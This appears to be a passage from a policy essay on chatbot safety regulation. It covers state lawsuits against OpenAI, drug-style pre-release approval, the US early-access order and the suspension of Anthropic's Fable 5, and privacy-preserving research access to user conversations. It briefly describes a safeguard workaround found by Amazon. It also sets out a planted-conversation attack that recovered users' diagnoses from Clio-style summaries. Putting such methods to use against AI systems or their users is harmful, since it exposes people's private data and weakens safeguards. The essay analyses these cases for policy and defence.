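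Texas followed on 23 October, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton, the state's attorney general, was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, who competes with OpenAI. Oregon sued on 17 November, seeking at least $2.035 billion and alleging that a new version of ChatGPT for teenagers failed to alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or eating disorders. Oregon's attorney general said that no specific incident in the state had prompted the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

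The states still have to prove these allegations. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main claim in the eight October suits is that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. A state might win on that claim without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Plaintiffs in the private suits, about sixteen of which come from the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners, will find it harder to avoid having to prove causation.

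OpenAI answers that it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. Both figures may well be accurate, but they describe typical users, and the suits are about a small minority. If 0.15% of teenage users were planning suicide and talked to ChatGPT for five hours a day, they would add less than 30 seconds to the daily average.

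In June a coalition of state attorneys general also requested information directly from OpenAI on a wide range of topics, and the company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

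## Should language models have to pass tests before release, as drugs do?

The states suing OpenAI are disputing ChatGPT's safety after hundreds of millions of people have used it. Drug companies have to show that a drug is safe before they can sell it, and some researchers want AI developers to do the same. Sam Altman also supported this at one point. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes his 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, in which he said he would set up an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary.

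### The case for approval

*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with 20 experts to compare the models behind chatbots with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, such as pacemakers. The institute judges the models at least as complex as these devices and more novel, with risks that could be as severe. It therefore wants developers to have to prove that a model is safe before selling it.

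Under one proposal, a developer would tell the regulator about any large training run and document the data and the expected risks. The finished model would then need approval, after an outside audit and possibly a trial in realistic conditions. A company that wanted to use the model in a critical area might need a second approval for that use. Once the model was on sale, the regulator could demand new evidence and force the company to restrict, suspend or retire it.

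Developers choose which tests to run and report in a system card. The FDA agrees on a drug's test protocol with the company in advance and can inspect the data, which makes it much harder for the company to run ten tests and submit only the best three. Disclosure rules also let a developer sell an AI system when nobody knows whether it is safe, whereas approval rules would require the developer to show that it is safe first.

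AI Now, an American research institute, thinks regulators may have the most power at the approval stage, because a company that can't sell without permission has a strong reason to cooperate. The FDA's record supports this. Drug companies send the agency the trials that approval depends on, but many sponsors post results late on ClinicalTrials.gov or fall behind on the safety studies required after approval. Fines are a weak substitute for withholding approval, since large technology companies can budget for them.

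Requiring approval may also produce new knowledge. AI Now cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI developers would similarly have to show what their products are good for, which policymakers have rarely asked them to do. AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and thinks approval would work much better for particular applications than for general-purpose models.

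### How far does the comparison with drugs hold?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments the company must run. They think it fits badly when the product is hard to define, when nobody can list the possible harms or estimate their likelihood, when harm can spread from one person to another, and when many parties share the work. The most advanced AI has all of these problems. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation, but they expect governments to need better tests and some experience with other AI rules before it could work.

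Drug trials test whether a drug is safe and effective for a particular disease at a particular dose, because the company applies to sell it for that use. A chatbot has no such defined use, and AI Now doubts that any testing of the underlying model could identify every possible harm in advance.

The benefit of a drug is easier to measure than the benefit of a language model. In a trial of a blood thinner, researchers can count strokes and bleeds, and both happen to the same group of patients. A regulator assessing a chatbot would have to decide questions such as how many hours of saved office work would justify one extra suicide. The people who benefited would also mostly not be the people who were harmed. For example, a hacker might use an AI assistant to rob someone who has never used one.

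AI developers also change their products much more often than drug manufacturers do. A tablet made this year contains what the trial patients took, and a manufacturer that wants to change it significantly has to go back to the FDA. DeepSeek's releases came about every two months, while the FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months. If reviewing a model took that long, DeepSeek would have replaced it several times before the regulator approved the first version.

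Deliberate misuse also makes test results a weaker guide to safety in use. Liver damage from a drug isn't deliberate, but someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime will keep rewording the request until something works. Even if the chatbot refuses ten thousand requests in testing, we learn little about how well it will hold up against that person.

In one respect, though, AI is much easier to test than a drug. A developer can run a million simulated conversations without hurting anyone, whereas a large drug trial often takes years and exposes patients to risk. If the conversations resembled real use and none went badly, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 3 in a million. No drug trial comes close to that precision, although a service with a billion conversations a day could still have 3,000 bad ones daily.

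### What else could a regulator approve?

One answer is for regulators to approve particular uses. A company that sold a chatbot for prescribing medicines would have to show that it prescribes well, which the regulator could measure. AI Now prefers this approach and would also require documentation of the underlying model, so that whoever tests the application knows what it is built on. But approving particular uses leaves out much of what people do with chatbots, such as asking for advice about their private lives.

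Another option is to regulate the developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers, whatever models they build and however people use them. A regulator could go further and approve a developer's procedures for testing, monitoring and withdrawing its models, much as food inspectors check a dairy's control points. The approval would still apply after a model was updated. The standards for approval would have to be demanding, because OpenAI followed its release procedure in April 2025, but that procedure didn't include a test for flattery.

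In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested that tests of medical devices using generative AI begin with the equivalent of a doctor's board exam, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Nobody can test such a device on every possible input, or a medical student on every possible case. The exam would cover clinical knowledge, analytic ability, safety behaviour, communication, and whether the device performs well across different groups of patients, and independent examiners might mark it.

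A device that passed would go on to real-world testing. For a low-risk product, this might mean running it on old patient records. A riskier one might have to work alongside doctors in a clinic, without affecting anyone's treatment, so that researchers could compare its answers with the doctors' answers. The standard could be a panel of qualified clinicians or a doctor of average ability. After approval, the manufacturer might have to keep monitoring the device and test it again from time to time, because its patients or the model underneath it may change.

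This is a sensible way to examine a product that nobody can test exhaustively, but exams are less informative about AI than about people. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023, though few people would have let it practice medicine. A student who can answer the exam questions usually has many other abilities that the exam doesn't measure, while a model may not, especially if similar questions were in its training data. A faulty model also makes the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas doctors' mistakes vary. The FDA's paper concerns devices with a stated medical purpose, so it doesn't address the hardest problem with general-purpose chatbots, which is that they have no single purpose to test against.

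### Which mistake costs more?

A regulator can approve a harmful system or keep a useful one from people who need it. Critics have long faulted drug regulators for the second mistake, as in Peltzman's critique of the 1962 drug law.

A pre-release review is worth its cost if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *b* × *t*

where *p* is the chance that the new system has a serious fault, *d* is the chance that the review finds it, and *H* is the harm the fault would do before anyone corrected it after release. On the other side, *b* is how much better off people are each day with the new system than with those they already have, and *t* is the length of the review in days.

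As a hypothetical example, if a new system is worth an extra $10 million a day, a 30-day review costs $300 million. If there is a 5% chance of a serious fault and the review would find half of such faults, it has a 2.5% chance of catching one, so it is worth its cost only if the fault would do more than $12 billion of harm ($300 million ÷ 0.025). A fault that the developer can reverse within a week, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would usually do far less damage than that, though an epidemic could do far more.

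The need for testing before release depends heavily on whether someone can correct a mistake later. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions and modify it for malicious purposes. Inspectors recovered nearly all of Massengill's poisonous medicine in 1937, but no inspector could recover every copy of a published model. Withdrawing a model is also useless once it has helped someone make a biological weapon, because that person no longer needs the model.

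For harms like these, the comparison with drugs matters less. A regulator can ask whether a model would give real help to someone planning mass murder without first deciding what the model is for or how much good it does. This seems to me the strongest reason to require approval before release, though such a requirement would cover only a small part of what can go wrong with a chatbot. The requirement also works poorly if a foreign company has already published the weights of an equally dangerous model.

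AEI argues that government licensing can come to protect established companies from competition, and prefers standards that develop through practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that high compliance costs could favour large developers, and suggests lighter rules for companies with few users.

Developers can sometimes avoid both mistakes by releasing a system with filters that are too strict and loosening them later. Anthropic did this with the biology filter on its Claude Fable 5 model, which at first blocked many harmless questions. The company estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

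### Early access in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

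The test concerns hacking, so it would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other possible gaps, such as major developers declining to take part or the review being too short to find the risks.

A week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

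Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the workaround could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the workaround had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US and British governments and private testers helped to attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before release. Their early access did not settle whether the model was safe enough to release. Either the testing missed a danger that the government was right about, or Anthropic was right and the government withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a minor fault.

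The government lifted the controls on 30 June and both models returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had also added a filter against Amazon's technique, though this meant blocking more harmless coding requests.

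On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). In July, two people told CNBC that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies got early access to the latest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

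### Is this already licensing?

Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare. Conner had made the case at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but after what happened to Anthropic, other developers can hardly treat a government request as optional. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, although a voluntary scheme should not require one.

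People with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already argued in June that the order made approval mandatory in practice.

Conner's description seems right for the largest American developers, but the arrangement lacks most of what makes drug approval useful. A drug company knows roughly what evidence the FDA wants, when to expect a decision and how to contest it. Without such rules, officials can favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one. The James Madison Institute warns that a president who controls releases could extract concessions from developers, including over their models' output. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department acted, so it was hard to dispel suspicions of a grudge, even if the security concern was real.

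The legal basis is also doubtful. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible but questions whether using a model remotely counts as an export, and an essay for the Harvard Law Review also expresses doubt that the export rules fit. According to Just Security, courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that no statute authorizes.

Congress could give the government the power to stop unsafe models. A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would go further, letting the government block unsafe models and overriding state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Anthropic says it supports a power to block unsafe releases if the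 process is set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts.

### Approval also requires disclosure

The FDA can judge a drug only because the company hands over its data. Approval therefore works as a disclosure requirement with an unusually strong penalty, since a company that withholds the evidence can't sell the drug. It also puts the data in front of experts with the power to act, who may never read a published system card.

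Much of what Anthropic promised the government after the June dispute is also disclosure. The company will give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them about significant ways around those safeguards, and send them its reports on misuse before publication. The June order followed a report from Amazon. Without that report, the government might not have known there was anything to review.

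The public has learned much less. In June the administration reportedly told the government's own AI evaluators to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). CBS News reported that officials finished the early-access framework in August but had not released it by 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework, which gives the big companies an advantage, as Stan points out (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

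The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page text of the framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

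Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to answer them, and a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities might help criminals. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the standard, its decisions and the reasons for them. The FDA publishes many of its reviews of approved drugs with the trade secrets removed, and Turner and colleagues used those reviews to check what journals had published about antidepressants. Without published reviews, nobody could make a similar check for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

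Regulators also need information after approval, and they need more of it for AI than for drugs because AI products keep changing. In a discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. That would get useful devices to patients sooner, but it is worthwhile only if the monitoring happens. Monitoring a chatbot means looking at what people say to it and what it says back.

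## Can real conversations be shared without exposing users?

Outsiders studying how people use chatbots have to rely on what the companies publish, public collections of chats, or conversations that users share with them directly.

### What companies publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published an analysis of about a million conversations, and Microsoft has published one of about 200,000, according to *Where can AI be used* (2026). All three used a language model to match conversations to a US government list of work activities. But Anthropic reported results for individual tasks and OpenAI for broad categories, so readers can't easily check one against the other.

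Later reports go further. Anthropic has studied about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gave figures by country for the first time. Google's *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making or editing images.

These reports mostly describe what people use chatbots for and rarely cover what goes wrong, though OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis are an exception. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent company reports don't mention erotic or pornographic uses, and that companies have little financial reason to be forthright. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says of the companies' data, "There is no independent source to corroborate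 it."

This doesn't mean that the figures are wrong. A company could answer every question it asks accurately and still never ask the awkward ones.

### Public collections of chats

WildChat is the best-known public collection of real chatbot conversations. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share models and data, and published the conversations with users' consent. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes WildChat as the largest public dataset of its kind.

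| Collection | Conversations | Source | People likely to be over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 1,039,785, from April 2023 to May 2024 | Free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Technical users and people who wanted free access |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million, from 2023 | A website for trying out and comparing models | People testing what models can do |
| ShareChat | About 143,000, from 2023 to 2025 | Links that users of five chatbots had made public | People with a conversation worth showing |

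WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M differ greatly from ordinary use. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) compared them with conversations on Anthropic's website. WildChat had many requests for help writing prompts for image generators, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that tested a model's abilities and limits. Both collections consist mostly of chats with models that few people still use. The French government runs a newer site, *compar:IA* (2026), which collects French speakers' conversations with various models and publishes them as open data.

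In August 2026 Reuel and researchers from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere launched the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets. It contains 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Outsiders can use it to compare companies, which they can't do with any single company's report. But it averages fewer than 500 conversations per model. OpenAI found signs of suicidal planning in 0.05% of ChatGPT's messages. At that rate, the Observatory's 85,633 exchanges would include about 43 with such signs, spread over 52 models and three years.

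### Donated chats and user reports

Some researchers ask users for their chat histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 Americans who agreed to share their ChatGPT and Gemini histories for payment. These histories let researchers follow the same person across conversations, but people willing to sell them may have less to hide than most users.

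Donors can also choose what to leave out. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 conversations donated by users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, and kept 145 after removing unsuitable role-play and very short chats. The transcripts didn't include the settings behind each character, so if a Character.AI character said something alarming, the researchers couldn't tell whether the company's model or a user's instructions caused it.

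A transcript also doesn't show whether the user got what they wanted. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that lets users submit a ChatGPT conversation with a note on what they were trying to do, how it went and how satisfied they were. In a two-week trial, 26 students filed 206 reports. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet they failed at their task in 23.1% of cases. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one.

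The students chose which conversations to report and were told to leave out anything sensitive, so 23.1% isn't ChatGPT's general failure rate. But the results suggest a company that looks only at satisfaction ratings will miss many failures. A similar form could ask people whether they followed a chatbot's medical advice and what happened next, which no company can learn from its chat logs.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

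In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of how people use Claude. The company believes this was the first time outsiders had run public independent studies on an AI company's usage data (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026).

Each group of researchers received results from about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, but never saw the conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample, and the researchers got back categories with the number of conversations in each. The samples excluded business customers and programmers using the API.

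Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied what work people give to AI and how much control they keep. In over half of the conversations, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, more than earlier research had suggested. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction and Claude assisted.

Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how people feel while using Claude. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. These patterns don't show which caused which, since a friendly user may also get warmer replies.

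METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, studied how much time Claude Code saves. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared this with how long the task actually took. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated. METR and the Oxford lab were still working on their full reports in August.

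The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Subject to this review, the researchers could publish results that made the company look bad. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the open-ended categories in each study because they described how users had got around its safeguards. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading categories.

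These terms gave the researchers a good deal of freedom, but Anthropic chose three groups it already knew and trusted. It also withheld the categories that a safety researcher might most want to see. There are good reasons not to publish ways around a safeguard, but those reasons are weaker when the information would go only to a trusted researcher. None of the three studies was mainly about harm to users.

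The researchers also had trouble checking their questions. They tested the questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some that worked well there gave misleading categories when Claude applied them to Anthropic's data.

### Why not publish the conversations?

People tell chatbots things they would tell few others, and deleting their names doesn't always hide who they are. In 2024 Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues searched WildChat for personal information that its curators' removal software had missed. They found identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Someone who wants a letter translated will usually paste in the whole letter, names included. The researchers also found detailed accounts of sexual preferences and drug use, which software that searches for names and phone numbers would miss.

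WildChat's users agreed to publication, but the people named in their letters did not. The curators later removed several sensitive chats (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026, *CLIOPATRA*), but they can't remove those chats from copies that other people have already downloaded.

Chatbot companies are often less careful about sharing data with advertisers and analytics firms. For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded where the data went. Seventeen shared some information with at least one outside company, and 15 sent out the conversation's web address or identifier. Three smaller services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable parts of the conversation to a Microsoft analytics tool.

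### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic ran the pilot with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Suppose a teacher in a small town asks Claude how to tell her headmaster that she has multiple sclerosis. Clio would process the conversation in five steps:

1. A model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Anthropic calls each answer a facet. Here it might be "advice on disclosing an illness at work".
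2. Software turns that answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and groups together conversations with similar numbers.
3. Clio drops any group that has too few conversations or too few different users.
4. A second model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to leave out private information.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

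Clio then sorts the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad topic such as writing and work down to narrower ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. When they tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations, it put 94% in the right broad category. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups.

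OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have built similar systems. OpenAI's system sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users, according to Annamalai and colleagues.

Clio has several layers of protection because no single one is reliable. But three of the five steps depend on a language model following its instructions, and a conversation that misleads one model may mislead the next.

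### Can an attacker recover private facts?

Annamalai and colleagues built their own copy of Clio and tried to recover the diagnosis from one person's chat. They mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. Their attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data.

When the copy ran on Qwen, a family of open models, the attacker recovered the disease in 65% of cases and was almost never wrong. With Claude models, the attacker recovered it in about 17% of cases and was never wrong. In a related test, Clio's final privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that gave away a disease.

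The attack became much harder with more data. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms still recovered only 2% of the diagnoses. That is still a serious failure for a system meant to reveal nothing about individuals.

Before Anthropic published the pilot's results, privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from them and couldn't. Anthropic had also considered an attacker who plants conversations. It judged such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, because an outsider wouldn't know the researchers' questions or the sampling dates until the study ended. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers and their acquaintances would know about the study in advance, and that the audit didn't rule out such an attack.

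Anthropic is probably right about the pilot. The attack can work only if the target's conversation is in the sample, which is unlikely if the sample includes one conversation in a thousand. But a law that made companies share data regularly with many groups would give attackers more chances. Peter Kairouz, one of the attack's authors, works at Google and helped create the main alternative to Clio. That could have made him readier to find fault with Clio, but it doesn't make the results less worrying.

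### Differential privacy

That alternative is Urania. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one conversation can affect the published results. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. Take two datasets, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one has an extra conversation. A program *M* is differentially private if, for any set of possible results *E*,

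Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

and the same holds with *x* and *x*′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with the teacher's conversation in the data as without it. Anyone reading the results would therefore learn almost nothing about her from the fact that her conversation was included. This remains true however much they already know about her, and even if they planted every other conversation in the data.

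Differential privacy usually protects a count, such as the number of conversations about multiple sclerosis, by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε, which is 14 when ε is 0.1. This noise makes no practical difference to a count of 50,000, but it makes a count of 10 meaningless. Because differential privacy hides anything that only a few people do, it can also hide rare harms, including some of the most serious.

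Urania adds noise when it groups the conversations and counts the size of each group. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword totals. A model writes each group's description using only the most common keywords, without seeing the conversations, so it can't repeat a name from one.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Urania covered 72% of the topics in the simplified Clio's summaries at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strongest, where the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. A language model that compared individual summaries rated Urania's better in 62 to 70% of cases, perhaps because they were more concise, but this comparison doesn't account for the lost topics.

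Even Urania's strongest setting gave a fairly weak guarantee. The epsilons for its separate steps add up to about 5, which would allow a result to be up to about 148 times as likely with a conversation as without it. The actual leakage is probably much smaller than this worst case. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania with an epsilon of 25, their guesses were right 15 to 51% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio.

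More data makes the trade-off between privacy and useful results easier. In Google's study of image requests, Tucker-Ray and colleagues used Urania with a total epsilon of at most 0.04 and still produced about 800 groups, such as sports jersey edits and birthday cards. Random sampling probably helped too, because a conversation outside the sample can't affect the results. But the groups covered common and mostly harmless uses, and the researchers dropped any group with fewer than 50 conversations.

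Urania's guarantee also covers only one conversation, and a person may have hundreds. In the worst case, the epsilons add up, so an epsilon of 0.04 for one conversation becomes 4 for a hundred, and the limit rises from 1.04 times as likely to about 55 times as likely. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) proposes protecting all of a person's conversations together by limiting each user's total contribution.

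### The court order for 20 million ChatGPT logs

A copyright lawsuit has forced OpenAI to hand over far more conversations than any researcher has received. The New York Times and other publishers accuse the company of training its models on their articles without permission, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced those articles. They first asked for 120 million conversations, and both sides settled on a sample of 20 million. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

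OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. A magistrate judge ordered it to produce all 20 million conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, as the National Law Review (2026) reports. Stein also rejected OpenAI's argument that this would invade its users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The users had no chance to refuse, but OpenAI removed identifying details first, and a court order restricts who can read the logs.

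OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company complied with the order. In March, the magistrate judge told it to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding tools that could search them (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

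The publishers also allege that OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own use, and that it made the 20 million sample unusable by blacking out so much of it. Both claims appear in a Ukrainian news report, Syzov's *OpenAI Hid Evidence in the ChatGPT Copyright Case* (2026). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

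American courts can force a company to hand over conversations despite its privacy objections. But the publishers' lawyers are looking for copied articles, and safety researchers can't use the logs.

### Can researchers demand access by law?

Researchers can sometimes demand data from large online platforms and search engines under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The article covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has formally designated them. Researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the company has its European base. They must be independent of commercial interests, be able to keep the data secure, and plan to study a large-scale risk in the EU, such as harm to children or public health. If the regulator approves the request, the company has to provide the data, though it can ask for changes to protect trade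 secrets or security.

Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since October 2025, so there is little evidence yet on how well this works. A separate part of Article 40 gives researchers access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

ChatGPT seems large enough to qualify. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to September 2025. At the start of 2026, the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. A company has four months to comply after designation. If the Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, researchers might get data about its search feature but not about personal conversations in which people ask for advice.

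The United States has no comparable federal law. Senators proposed one for social media, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, in 2022 and 2023, but Congress didn't pass it. California's SB 53 doesn't give researchers access to conversations either.

### Summaries or full conversations?

Summaries are good for finding common uses that nobody expected, but much less useful for working out how a conversation went wrong. In the tests with simulated vulnerable users, chatbots' replies became more concerning over several exchanges. A researcher who saw only the label "emotional support" would not know this.

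Minimum group sizes can also hide rare harms entirely. Suppose 125 of 250,000 sampled conversations (0.05%) involve suicidal planning, and the chatbot encourages the user in a tenth of them. Those roughly 12 conversations would be too few to appear if the minimum group size were 50. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, partly because the Imperial College team linked one group to a popular open-source project. This will protect users better but hide more rare failures.

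The labels can be misleading. Anthropic instructs Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, and Claude tends to find a problem when asked to look for one. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same conversations can also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore strongly advises against using these groups to measure how often a harm occurs. It had checked how accurately Clio identified conversation topics, but not Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which the Oxford lab was studying.

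Tamkin and colleagues explain that when Anthropic's safety team looks for misuse, it runs Clio without the minimum group size or the final privacy check, and can trace the results to individual accounts. A few authorised employees can then read flagged conversations. This is reasonable for a company enforcing its own rules, but it suggests that the summaries outsiders receive are not enough to find many of the harms they might look for.

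Researchers with access to full conversations would still need a language model to sort through hundreds of thousands of them, and it would make some of the same mistakes, but they could check its work. If they read 300 randomly chosen conversations and found no wrong labels, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 1%. A reasonable compromise would be to publish summaries and let a few approved researchers, or the outside assessors that some companies now admit, read a small random sample of conversations under strict security. Similarly, drug safety researchers using Sentinel can check some patients' medical charts when the coded records aren't enough.

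Who chooses the questions may matter even more. In Anthropic's pilot, the researchers chose them, but Anthropic decided which researchers took part. Under Article 40, a regulator decides who gets access, which is better for researchers whose questions the company would rather not have answered.

### Has sharing data led to any safety fixes?

Companies have used conversations with their users to fix problems. Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that was using Claude to write search-engine spam. It also showed that the company's safety filters were wrongly flagging job applications and Dungeons & Dragons statistics, while often missing translations of sexually explicit text. But Anthropic found these problems in its own data and didn't need to share it.

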